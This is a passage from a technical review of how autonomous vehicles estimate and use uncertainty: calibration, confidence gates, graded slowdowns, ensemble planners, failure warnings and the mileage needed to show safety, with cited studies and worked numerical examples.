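Even with the best measured results, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, because unfamiliar objects cover so little of the map. Motorcycles occupied about 0.02% of the cells in the test frames, or 8 of 40,000. A threshold that caught 95% of the motorcycle cells would also flag almost 8,800 ordinary ones. Software could discard isolated cells or check only those in the car's path, but it would need to remove nearly all the false alarms without removing the motorcycle.

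Part of the difficulty comes from the view from above. Yu and colleagues trained another evidential network on ordinary camera images and measured how well it detected animals, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are genuine and so falls when false alarms outnumber real objects. The score was 47% in the camera images but fell to 7% when they projected the same uncertainties onto the map using the true geometry. They suggest that the network marks too large an area around each animal and that perspective stretches the excess across the ground.

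Bad weather and camera faults weakened both kinds of warning. Yu and colleagues applied artificial corruptions to the nuScenes images and tested their best method with the CVT design. The figures are AUROCs at the most severe level of corruption.

| Condition | Detecting wrong cells | Detecting unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Snow | 0.75 | 0.68 |
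| Failed cameras | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Lost frames | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Fog did modest damage, while snow and missing frames did much more. With missing frames, catching 95% of the unfamiliar cells would also mean flagging 90% of the familiar ones. Ordinary software can detect a missing frame without using the network's uncertainty, but there is no such simple check for snow.

### Forecasts of what other drivers will do

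Testers can check the weights that a motion forecaster gives to possible paths the way they check a classifier's confidence. Of the cyclists to whom it gives a 0.2 chance of turning left, one in five should turn left. Testers can also check the spread around each path, which usually grows with time, by counting how often the true position falls within it. Each road user follows only one path, so both checks need many similar cases.

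A common accuracy score for forecasters measures only the distance between the true path and the closest predicted one, so the weights don't affect it. If the cyclist turns left, a forecaster that gave the left turn a weight of 0.01 scores as well as one that gave it 0.2, provided their left-turn paths are equally accurate. The negative log-likelihood also depends on the weights, which alone contribute 4.6 for the first forecaster and 1.6 for the second.

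Forecasting whether a driver will change lanes is a simpler version of the problem, because it has only three possible answers. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering*, estimate the probability that a car on a motorway will stay in its lane, move left or move right within the next one to six seconds. Their inputs are the car's speed and acceleration, and the distances and relative speeds of the vehicles around it. A filter updates the probabilities with every new observation $O_t$:

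$$P(I_t \mid O_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(O_t \mid I_t)\sum_{I_{t-1}} P(I_t \mid I_{t-1})\,P(I_{t-1} \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $I_t$ is the driver's intention at time $t$. The sum carries the previous estimate forward, allowing for the driver to change intention, and the first factor measures how well the new observation fits each intention. This makes the forecast fluctuate less than one that starts over with each frame.

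The filter can also create overconfidence by counting nearly the same evidence more than once. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.90 that the car will stay in its lane and 0.05 for a lane change to each side. The car then drifts slightly to the left, which is six times as probable before a left change as when staying in lane, and a fifth as probable before a right change. The probability of a left change rises to 0.25. If the next two frames show the same drift and the filter assumes that the driver's intention stays the same, the probability rises to 0.67 and then 0.92. At 25 frames a second, all three frames lie within a tenth of a second and contain hardly more evidence than one. The same double counting occurs when software combines data from two cameras as if their errors were independent. Kılınç and colleagues add a recalibration step after the filter, which can correct for this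 on average.

Missing observations are another source of false confidence. If a lorry hides the car in the next lane and the software fills the gap with a default value, the forecaster may treat that value as a real observation. One model averages over all the values the missing observation could have had, so the gap adds no evidence for any intention. A second model fills in an estimate instead, but handles a large number of inputs better.

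Earlier results on the calibration of such forecasts are mixed. Kılınç and colleagues cite a forecasting model by Ozkan and colleagues whose ECE was 0.043 before any correction and 0.038 after temperature scaling, which is good calibration for this field. They also cite early work on lane changes in which softmax networks were highly confident in wrong predictions and on unfamiliar inputs. They think calibration with incomplete observations has not been studied enough.

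Kılınç and colleagues use the highD dataset, which is unusually clean. It contains about 45,000 kilometres of motorway driving, all filmed from above by a drone in sunny daylight. The drone recorded every neighbouring vehicle, whereas a car's own sensors miss some that are hidden behind others. Kılınç and colleagues imitate this by deleting observations at random. Real gaps are less random, because a large lorry can hide the same vehicle for many seconds, and that vehicle may be the one whose movement matters most.

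Checking the confidence of an end-to-end network is harder because its output is a path for the car itself. If the recorded driver braked and the network's path changes lanes, both may have been safe, so the difference does not prove an error. Developers can instead have the network predict the probability of an event they can observe, as Mao and colleagues did for whether a model car would stay near its path. Models that describe the scene in words have a related problem because they assign probabilities to words. "The road is clear" and "the lane is free" may mean the same thing but divide the probability between them, so the probability of either sentence is not the probability that the road is clear.

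## Letting uncertainty decide when a vehicle slows, stops or asks for help

A driving system can use its uncertainty to decide whether to keep driving, slow down, stop or ask a person for help. If a mistake is much worse than a stop, this works only when predictions with very high confidence are almost always right. In simulators, uncertainty has predicted most lane-keeping failures a few seconds ahead and has helped planners on unfamiliar roads, but it often fails to flag new kinds of input. The experiments so far have used simulators, model cars and a race car on a track of cones, not road cars in traffic.

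### When driving on is worth the risk

Suppose a network labels the lane "clear" with confidence $c$. If the confidence is calibrated, the label is wrong with probability $1-c$. Let $C_{\text{err}}$ be the cost of driving on when the lane is blocked, and $C_{\text{fb}}$ the cost of the fallback. Driving on is cheaper on average only if

$$(1-c)\,C_{\text{err}} < C_{\text{fb}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c > 1-\frac{C_{\text{fb}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

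Suppose driving on after a wrong prediction has a loss of 1,000 and stopping has a loss of 1. Driving on then has the lower expected loss only if the vehicle's confidence is above 0.999. At a confidence of 0.99, the expected loss is 10 for driving on and 1 for stopping.

This rule is very sensitive to overconfidence. If 2% of the labels with confidence 0.999 are wrong, driving on has an average loss of 20, compared with 1 for stopping. Yet the confidence is off by only 1.9 percentage points, which would count as good calibration in most of the tests described so far.

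The penalty assigned to a fallback depends on where the car is. It may be 1 for stopping beside a kerb and 50 for stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, where the higher penalty lowers the required confidence to 0.95. The penalty should include the dangers of the fallback, such as a collision from behind.

A gate can use a score that is not a true probability, as long as errors become rarer as the score rises. Engineers can use held-out data to find the score at which the error rate drops to 0.1% and set the threshold there. But this threshold, like a fitted temperature, is right only for conditions that resemble the held-out data.

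### Accepting fewer predictions

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. They describe a gate by its acceptance rate (the share of cases in which it lets the system act) and its error rate on those cases. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 and gives a medical example of the trade-off between the two rates. A program that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care was right 35% of the time when it had to answer every case. Accuracy rose to 86% when it accepted only the most confident 8% of cases, and to 98.6% when it accepted 0.9%, though a car with so low an acceptance rate would hardly move.

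Raising the threshold does not always improve accuracy. Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy of all predictions with confidence of at least $t$. For a higher threshold $t_2 > t_1$,

$$A(t_1) = w\,A(t_2) + (1-w)\,A(t_1,t_2)$$

where $A(t_1,t_2)$ is the accuracy in the band between the two thresholds and $w$ is the share of predictions above $t_1$ that are also above $t_2$. If the band is more accurate than the predictions above it, rejecting it lowers the accuracy of what remains. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone and proves that accuracy never falls with a rising threshold exactly when there are none.

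Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy of this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 120 | 79% |
| Medium | 300 | 270 | 84% |
| High | 500 | 400 | 80% |

Rejecting the low band helps, but rejecting the medium band as well makes the gate less accurate. Feature collapse could cause this on a road, because the network gives near-maximum confidence to an unknown obstacle that it treats as empty road. Doku calls the theorem's conditions straightforward and recommends the theorem mainly as a check that developers can run on held-out data.

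Doku also tested gates on predictions of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For new viewers, the typical error fell steadily as the gate rejected more predictions. When the program learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 when the gate rejected 10% of predictions, then rose to 1.035 at 25%. Having many old ratings does little to show whether a viewer's taste has changed. Similarly, a network may have seen thousands of images of a junction before roadworks altered it.

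Resetting the thresholds with recent ratings did not help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Using disagreement among five models worked better, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001, though not steadily, with one small rise. The evidence that gates fail under this kind of change comes mainly from this one set of film ratings.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A hard gate responds in the same way whether the confidence is just below the threshold or far below it. If the confidence flickers between 0.9989 and 0.9991 from one frame to the next, a car with a threshold of 0.999 would keep switching between braking and driving. A graded response avoids this by giving the car intermediate options. Suppose that slowing down costs 0.2 and reduces the cost of a mistake from 1,000 to 100. The expected costs are then:

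| Calibrated confidence in "clear" | Full speed | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 2.2 | 1 |

Each option is best in one of the rows. A graded response also limits the damage from overconfidence. At a stated confidence of 0.999, the car slows down, and if the true error rate is 2%, the expected loss is 2.2 instead of 20 at full speed.

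Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested graded speeds on a driverless race car from a student competition, on tracks marked with coloured cones. They used a random-set neural network, which can assign probability to a set of classes, such as "medium left or hard left", when it cannot tell them apart. The network predicted from a camera image whether the track ahead was straight or had an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary convolutional network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

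The car's planner requested a speed based on a map of the cones, and the software then reduced it according to the entropy of the network's prediction:

| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (stop) |

On an ordinary track, the car kept close to the requested speed for about 35 seconds, then slowed in the harder sections, sometimes almost to a stop. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the software cut the speed for much of the run and often brought it near zero. Manchingal and colleagues do not report how often the car hit a cone or left the track. Their test shows that uncertainty can control a real vehicle's speed as it drives, but not that doing so makes the vehicle safer.

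The thresholds were also lenient. Entropy over seven classes can reach at most 2.81 bits. If the network split its probability evenly among four of the seven layouts, the entropy would be 2 bits and the car would keep its full speed. When the network misclassified a hard right turn as an easy left, the entropy averaged 2.31 bits, which still allows 80% of the requested speed.

### Passing uncertainty through the whole system

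A gate on one module cannot respond to what happens in the others. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue that errors spread from one component to the next, so designers should judge each error by its final effect on driving. They propose that every component estimate the uncertainty of its output and pass that estimate on.

Suppose a detector gives a shape at the roadside a 0.3 probability of being a cyclist, and a forecaster estimates that a cyclist there would swerve into the lane with probability 0.2. If the detector passes on only its most likely answer, "no cyclist", the planner drives on at full speed. With the probability as well, the planner can calculate a 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 chance of a cyclist in the lane. If hitting a cyclist is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, the vehicle should stop when the risk exceeds 0.001, and this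 risk is 60 times that.

The calculated risk is accurate only if its inputs are. If the network overestimates the probability of a cyclist and the true value is 0.003, the true risk is 0.0006 and the car brakes unnecessarily.

### Choosing a plan that every network accepts

Planners can also use disagreement among networks to choose a more cautious route. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble to imitate an expert driver. Each member $q_k$ scores a candidate plan $y$ for a scene $x$ by how likely the expert would be to drive that way. The planner rates the plan by its lowest score,

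$$\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

and chooses the plan with the highest rating. When the car has a destination, a second term rewards plans that lead towards it. The table gives invented scores for two ways of entering a roundabout.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at speed | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Slow down first | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

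A planner that used only member 1 would enter at speed, and so would one that averaged the scores. The worst-case planner slows down because one member scores the faster plan as very unlike expert driving.

Filos and colleagues trained the networks on one town in the CARLA driving simulator, with CARLA's autopilot as the expert. They tested the networks on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks, such as driving on hills and roundabouts, that differ from the training data. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

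| Task | Runs | Single network | Ensemble, best case | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

The best-case planner used the same kind of ensemble but judged each plan by the most favourable score any member gave it. It did much worse than the other two ensemble planners, so the gain came from how those two combined the scores. The worst-case rule was not clearly better than averaging, and some results are imprecise, with standard errors on unusual turns of 11 points for the single network and 14 for the worst-case planner. Caution was also not enough on roundabouts, where even the most successful planner failed in 58% of runs. If no member has learned to drive a roundabout, the plan with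 the best worst-case score may still be a bad one.

Filos and colleagues tested whether uncertainty gives warning of a crash by collecting 50 crashes for each method and examining the scores four seconds before impact. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a useful warning sign, while the score from a single network was not. They present this result as a plot, without a detection rate or false alarm rate.

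Filos and colleagues also built a version that asks an expert, again the simulator's autopilot, for help when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. It learns from the expert's response, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose as it received more demonstrations. The method may forget earlier skills as it learns new ones, a problem the researchers leave open.

Computing time is another obstacle. Choosing from 64 fixed paths was 20 times faster than searching for the best path. It worked equally well on familiar roads but noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes, where caution matters most.

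### Warnings a few seconds before a failure

End-to-end networks do not label objects, so a system that decides when to slow, stop or ask for help must use the uncertainty of the driving command. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) studied this uncertainty in networks that drive from camera images, in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. Filos and colleagues credit them with the idea of examining the last four seconds before an incident. A follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), uses Bayesian methods to estimate the probability that the car stays safe.

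In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested such warnings on 265 failures in the Udacity driving simulator. A network trained only in sunny weather steered the car, which had to keep to its lane at 30 miles per hour. Some failures came from darkness, rain, snow or fog, and others from deliberately faulty versions of the network in sunshine. Grewal and colleagues measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering angle across the members of an ensemble or the passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

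They set the alarm threshold from the scores in normal sunny driving, then checked for alarms in the three seconds before each failure. Their main measure, the F3 score, combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (the share of failures that were predicted), and gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

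A predictor that catches every failure still scores 88% when more than half of its alarms are false. Every column of the table except the last gives averages over the three groups of failures and the three seconds.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 80% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76% | 69% |
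| SelfOracle (image reconstruction) | 60% | 79% | 75% | 61% |
| ThirdEye (attention maps) | 24% | 88% | 66% | 62% |

The ensemble of five took only 2.5 milliseconds per image because the steering networks are tiny and ran in parallel. It had the same recall as the ensemble of 50 but raised more false alarms.

The ensemble of 50 detected every failure three seconds ahead in extreme weather, but only 70% in milder rain, fog and snow. A slightly unfamiliar image can make the car leave the road without making the ensemble's members disagree much.

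Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator, where three seconds was enough to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour. The car covers 40 metres in that time. Hard braking from that speed takes about 13 metres on a dry road. On snow, where the tyres may allow a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared, it takes 45 metres, so the car could not stop in time. Slowing down might still help it stay in its lane, but Grewal and colleagues tested only the predictions and did not use the alarms to control the car.

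The precision figures would also be lower on real roads, where failures are much rarer. The ensembles' thresholds are set for an expected one false alarm per 1,000 windows of normal driving, or one every 17 minutes with one-second windows. If the car would otherwise fail once in 100 hours, it would have about 380 false alarms for each failure it predicted.

Similar monitors can check whether the car has left its operational design domain. *Defensive Perception* (2023) uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate how well a segmentation network is working and to warn when the car enters conditions new to the network, such as night, dawn, rain or snow. This method is better suited to changes that affect the whole image than to a single strange object.

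Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe monitors that combine diagnostic information from the whole perception system, rather than relying on a network's own confidence, to detect a fault and identify its source. For instance, a monitor might flag a fault when the lidar detects an obstacle where the camera network confidently reports none. In simulator tests with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the monitors outperformed the baselines with negligible extra computation, and Antonante and colleagues conclude that they could prevent accidents.

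### The threshold matters more than the method

In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) asked whether a better measure of uncertainty changes what a robot does. They studied human activity recognition from video or wearable sensors, not driving, and used a gate to decide whether a robot should act on each prediction. They compared seven uncertainty scores: four from the softmax output, two from Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes, and one from an ensemble of three networks.

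The scores were useful only if the network was accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues trained the same design on 5% to 70% of the training data and looked for the accuracy at which uncertainty began to rank errors consistently across repeated training runs.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy of the full network | Accuracy needed for a consistent ranking | AUROC for new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 63.5% | about 58% | 0.35 |
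| iAssist | 8 | 96.5% | about 70% | 0.49 |
| GTEA | 20 | 46% | about 33% | 0.42 |

Above that level, the choice of score made little difference. On EGO4D, all seven scores separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.67. When thresholds were set to give every score the same acceptance rate, each of the other six led to the same decision as softmax entropy at least 97.8% of the time. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect. The error rate fell from 36.5% when the gate accepted every prediction to 19.9% when it accepted only the most confident tenth.

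They then connected the EGO4D predictions to a simple simulated robot that had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. The activity labels were unrelated to navigation, so the researchers assigned each one to a direction by a fixed rule. A wrong direction could cause a collision, and a refusal made the robot wait, which carried a fixed penalty. They chose thresholds that accepted between 50% and 90% of the predictions on the original data. From the strictest threshold to the loosest, the collision rate rose from 0.07 to 0.35 and the average penalty from 1.52 to 3.73. At the same acceptance rate, the four scores compared in the simulation had nearly the same collision rate. Collisions and penalties rose substantially when the robot went straight on after a refusal instead of waiting.

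To choose a threshold, Gaus and colleagues apply the cost rule to a whole set of predictions. With acceptance rate $a$ and error rate $r$ among the accepted predictions, the average cost is

$$J = C_{\text{err}}\, r\, a + C_{\text{fb}}\,(1-a)$$

Their EGO4D figures give the following costs when the fallback costs 1:

| Cost of an error | Accept everything | Accept the most confident tenth | Accept nothing |
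|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 365 | 20.8 | 1 |

At the cost ratio of 1,000 used earlier for a car, even the stricter gate is about 20 times as bad as never acting. No threshold can make up for a network that is often wrong even in its most confident predictions.

The finding that methods hardly differ can be reconciled with the results of Grewal and colleagues, whose ensembles did much better than dropout. Their two methods had almost the same recall and differed mostly in false alarms, and Gaus and colleagues removed that kind of difference by matching the acceptance rates. A vehicle cannot match these rates in new conditions, because its threshold comes from earlier data and the scores of different methods may rise by different amounts.

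Gaus and colleagues also tested their gates on degraded data by removing half the frames from each EGO4D sequence. The scores ranked errors as well as before, but the test was mild, since accuracy fell only slightly, to about 61%. The reported error rate among accepted predictions dropped to 11.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of the intact data, so the stable ranking is the safer result.

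The gates did not recognise new activities. When the researchers left a fifth of the classes out of training, uncertainty was near or below chance at detecting them (last column of the dataset table). On EGO4D, average confidence was 0.74 for new activities and 0.66 for familiar ones, so a gate would accept the new ones more readily. Detection improved to an AUROC of 0.67 when the omitted classes were the rarest. Gaus and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a separate mechanism for new classes. This is consistent with the poor detection of motorcycles that Yu and colleagues found in street scenes.

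### Predicting whether the car will stay safe

The cost rule needs the probability that an action will cause harm, and the probability of a wrong label is only a rough substitute. Mistaking a lorry for a bus rarely matters, and a car that labels everything correctly can still take a bend too fast. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, therefore use recent camera images to predict whether a vehicle will be safe a given number of time steps later. They tested this on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars, which counted as unsafe when they left their lane.

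Some of the systems predict safety directly, while others first forecast what the camera will see and then judge whether that scene is safe. Recalibration helped both kinds. For the physical cars at the longest horizon, 90 steps, it reduced the ECE of one direct predictor from 0.28 to 0.07, but another still had an ECE of 0.21. Yes-or-no predictions were less reliable at longer horizons. At 180 steps, the systems for the simulated racing car misclassified between 34% and 54% of unsafe cases as safe.

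Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction to bound the gap between the predicted probability and the true one. At the 95% level, the average bound was 0.09 for the simulated racing car and 0.06 for the physical cars. With a bound of 0.06, the worst-case probability of safety is never above 0.94. A vehicle that uses this worst-case value to minimize expected loss should act only if a mistake would be less than about 17 times as bad as the fallback. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of similar predictions, not to each moment of driving, and it requires independent runs under the same conditions.

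Forecast images can cause errors in the evaluator, the part of the system that classifies scenes as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, the evaluator classified 0.4% of unsafe scenes as safe on normal images, but 53% on distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the evaluator during use. Their method makes several altered copies of an image and changes the evaluator's weights so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more certain. The method uses no labels, so if the evaluator makes the same mistake on every copy, the adjustment can make it more confident in that mistake.

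### What simulators and small vehicles leave untested

Simulators let researchers cause hundreds of failures without hurting anyone. Mao and colleagues chose simulators partly because recorded road data contain few safety violations. But the researchers also decide what can go wrong, so the tests leave out hazards they didn't think of. Even the confusing track for the race car contained only cones, in an arrangement the team had planned.

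The tests also leave out many of the things that can go wrong during a fallback. Grewal and colleagues studied lane-keeping and left city driving for later work, so their results do not cover how other drivers might brake or swerve when an automated car slows unexpectedly. Filos and colleagues assumed that the car always knows its exact position, which may not hold in the conditions where it most needs help, such as heavy snow or a long tunnel.

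The simulated expert that took over in their tests also had direct access to the simulation. A remote person would have to work out the scene from camera images while the car was still moving, and those might be the same foggy images that made the network uncertain.

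## How reliable a confidence gate must be and whether that can be shown

A network can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be confidently wrong in every scene where the car is in danger. This would happen if it labeled every scene with a confidence of 0.99 and was right in the 99% of scenes that are familiar but wrong in the 1% that are unfamiliar and dangerous. Its accuracy would equal its confidence, so its ECE would be zero.

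A confidence gate can't separate this network's right answers from its wrong ones, because both have the same score, as with the earlier network that always answered "cat" with confidence 0.7. Recalibration would change nothing, since the network is already calibrated overall. The fault appears only when a tester measures familiar and unfamiliar scenes separately and finds that the network is underconfident by 1 percentage point in familiar scenes and overconfident by 99 points in unfamiliar ones.

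A gate must therefore be calibrated within each condition that matters, such as fog, night or roadworks, and not only on average. No method can guarantee calibration for every input, for much the same reason that useful prediction sets cannot have guaranteed coverage for every input. Engineers have to choose the conditions and collect labelled scenes from each, which they cannot do for objects nobody has anticipated.

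### Missed hazards and needless stops

A confidence gate can fail by letting a hazard through or by refusing when the road is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an unfamiliar hazard once every 10,000 miles and the gate misses 5% of them. One hazard then gets past the gate every 200,000 miles. Suppose also that the gate decides once a second and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the time. The car would then slow or stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour. At 30 miles per hour, it takes 333 hours to cover 10,000 miles, so there would be about 1,200 needless slowdowns or stops for each hazard the car met.

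Moving the threshold lowers either the miss rate or the false refusal rate and raises the other. In a simple model, the uncertainty scores of ordinary scenes and of hazards follow two bell curves of equal width, with the hazards' curve centred higher. The centres must be 4.7 standard deviations apart to achieve a 5% miss rate with 0.1% false refusals. The table shows the error rates at other thresholds for the same two curves.

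| Threshold | Hazards missed | Miles per missed hazard | Needless refusals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 1,000,000 | 29 |
| Medium | 5% | 200,000 | 3.6 |
| Lenient | 15% | 67,000 | 0.4 |

Curves this far apart correspond to an AUROC of 0.9996. With an AUROC of 0.96, a gate that caught 95% of hazards would reject 20% of ordinary seconds, or about 730 an hour. The model is crude, but its result is close to what Yu and colleagues measured for deer on their street maps, an AUROC of 0.96 with false alarms in 18% of familiar cells.

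On a road, errors come in runs because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and this changes the counts above. If low sun triggers false refusals that last 20 seconds each, the 3.6 refusals an hour become one longer episode every five and a half hours, which passengers might prefer. But this clustering also makes a common remedy, acting only after two refusals in a row, ineffective. The rule would cut false refusals to one every 278 hours if errors were independent, but it would remove almost none if they came in 20-second runs.

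Correlation between errors does more harm to the miss rate. Suppose a hazard stays in view for five frames and the gate has a 50% chance of missing it in each. If the errors were independent, the gate would miss the hazard in all five frames only about 3% of the time. But if the gate misses a grey metal sheet because the network maps it to the same features as empty road, it will probably miss the sheet in every frame, and the chance of missing such a hazard in all five stays near 50%. A developer who measures only the error rate per frame cannot tell which figure applies.

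### How many miles the evidence takes

Suppose a car fails with probability $p$ in each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability of no failure in $n$ miles is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a fleet fails at a rate of $p$ per mile, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. The fleet must therefore drive about $3/p$ miles without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below $p$.

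*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to whole vehicles, using 2013 US rates for human drivers as benchmarks. The table gives the miles a fleet would need to drive at 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
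| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is much higher than in the first because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the fleet an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

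Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, accepts the arithmetic but questions the small fleet size. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the same distance in 14 years.

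Real fleets now fall between these two cases. Alphabet's head said in October 2026 that its driverless taxi company, Waymo, had passed 300 million autonomous miles (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). The fleet adds about 50 million more each quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). The total is enough to detect a 20% difference in injuries or crashes, if the human drivers being compared use similar roads and report their crashes as fully as Waymo does. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

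For deaths, 300 million miles is just above the table's lowest requirement, 275 million, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At its current pace, Waymo would reach 11 billion miles in a little over 50 years.

A fleet's safety record, which the next section covers, reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, not just the gate. A car with a useless gate could have an excellent record because its lidar, map or remote staff prevented the accidents. Many of the gate's misses would also go unrecorded, such as when the network labels a blocked lane "clear" but the car happens to turn off before reaching the obstacle.

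### Why the evidence weakens

The $3/p$ rule assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing its software. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and receives a new network every month, each version drives about 17 million miles. Even if there are no deaths in those miles, they show only that the version's death rate is below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 16 times the human benchmark. Miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence if an update changes little, but how much they count is a judgement about the software that can't be made from the mileage alone.

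Testing a gate directly seems to require much less driving. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of hazards, the gate must catch about 60 in a row, which would take 600,000 miles at one hazard per 10,000 miles. This works only if the 60 are a fair sample of future hazards, which is hard to ensure because unfamiliar objects differ from one another.

By a standard estimate due to Good and Turing, the chance that the next hazard is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of hazards seen. If testers have recorded 1,000 hazards and 150 were the only one of their kind, the chance is 15%. A gate that catches every recorded kind but only half of the new ones would miss 7.5% of future hazards, even though it missed none of the recorded hazards.

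Training a second model to recognise past failures has the same problem, because the errors a model makes on one set of data are a poor guide to its errors on another. Doku tried this on film ratings, labelling those the main model had predicted badly as exceptions. The second model separated exceptions from ordinary cases with an AUROC of 0.71 on its training data, but only 0.61 to 0.62 on new data under three kinds of shift.

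Showing that the accepted predictions are wrong less than 0.1% of the time takes 3,000 independent scenes without an error. Showing calibration within conditions means repeating this test for every combination of conditions. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light and ten types of road make 200 combinations, which require 600,000 labelled scenes in total. Because the scenes must be independent, 3,000 frames from one drive through fog would count as little more than one observation of fog.

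Published tests of gates are far smaller. In one of their activity-recognition tests, Gaus and colleagues removed half of the frames, and a gate on wearable-sensor data then had an error rate of 0.10% among accepted predictions. This is about the level the cost rule requires when a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a stop. But the test set held 6,514 samples, so the figure represents at most seven errors in a pass through the set, and the true rate could easily be 0.2%.

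### Whether a network can learn to detect novelty

More data would not solve the problem if a network cannot learn from familiar examples to recognize unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when it can. The paper calls detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only familiar examples approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. It proves that no algorithm can do this when every combination is possible.

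Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones, because some inputs could come from either source. Detection can remain hard even without overlap. Suppose a training set contains no horse-drawn carriages. They might be ordinary traffic that the sample missed in one city, but truly novel in another. A detector trained on the same images gives the same answer in both cities, so it is wrong in one of them. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{10{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels, so meeting it helps a developer little.

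Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection of unfamiliar data is learnable. If only a finite number of familiar distributions is possible, detection is learnable if and only if one classifier can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every possible kind of unfamiliar data at once. This condition can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect any one detector to work everywhere.

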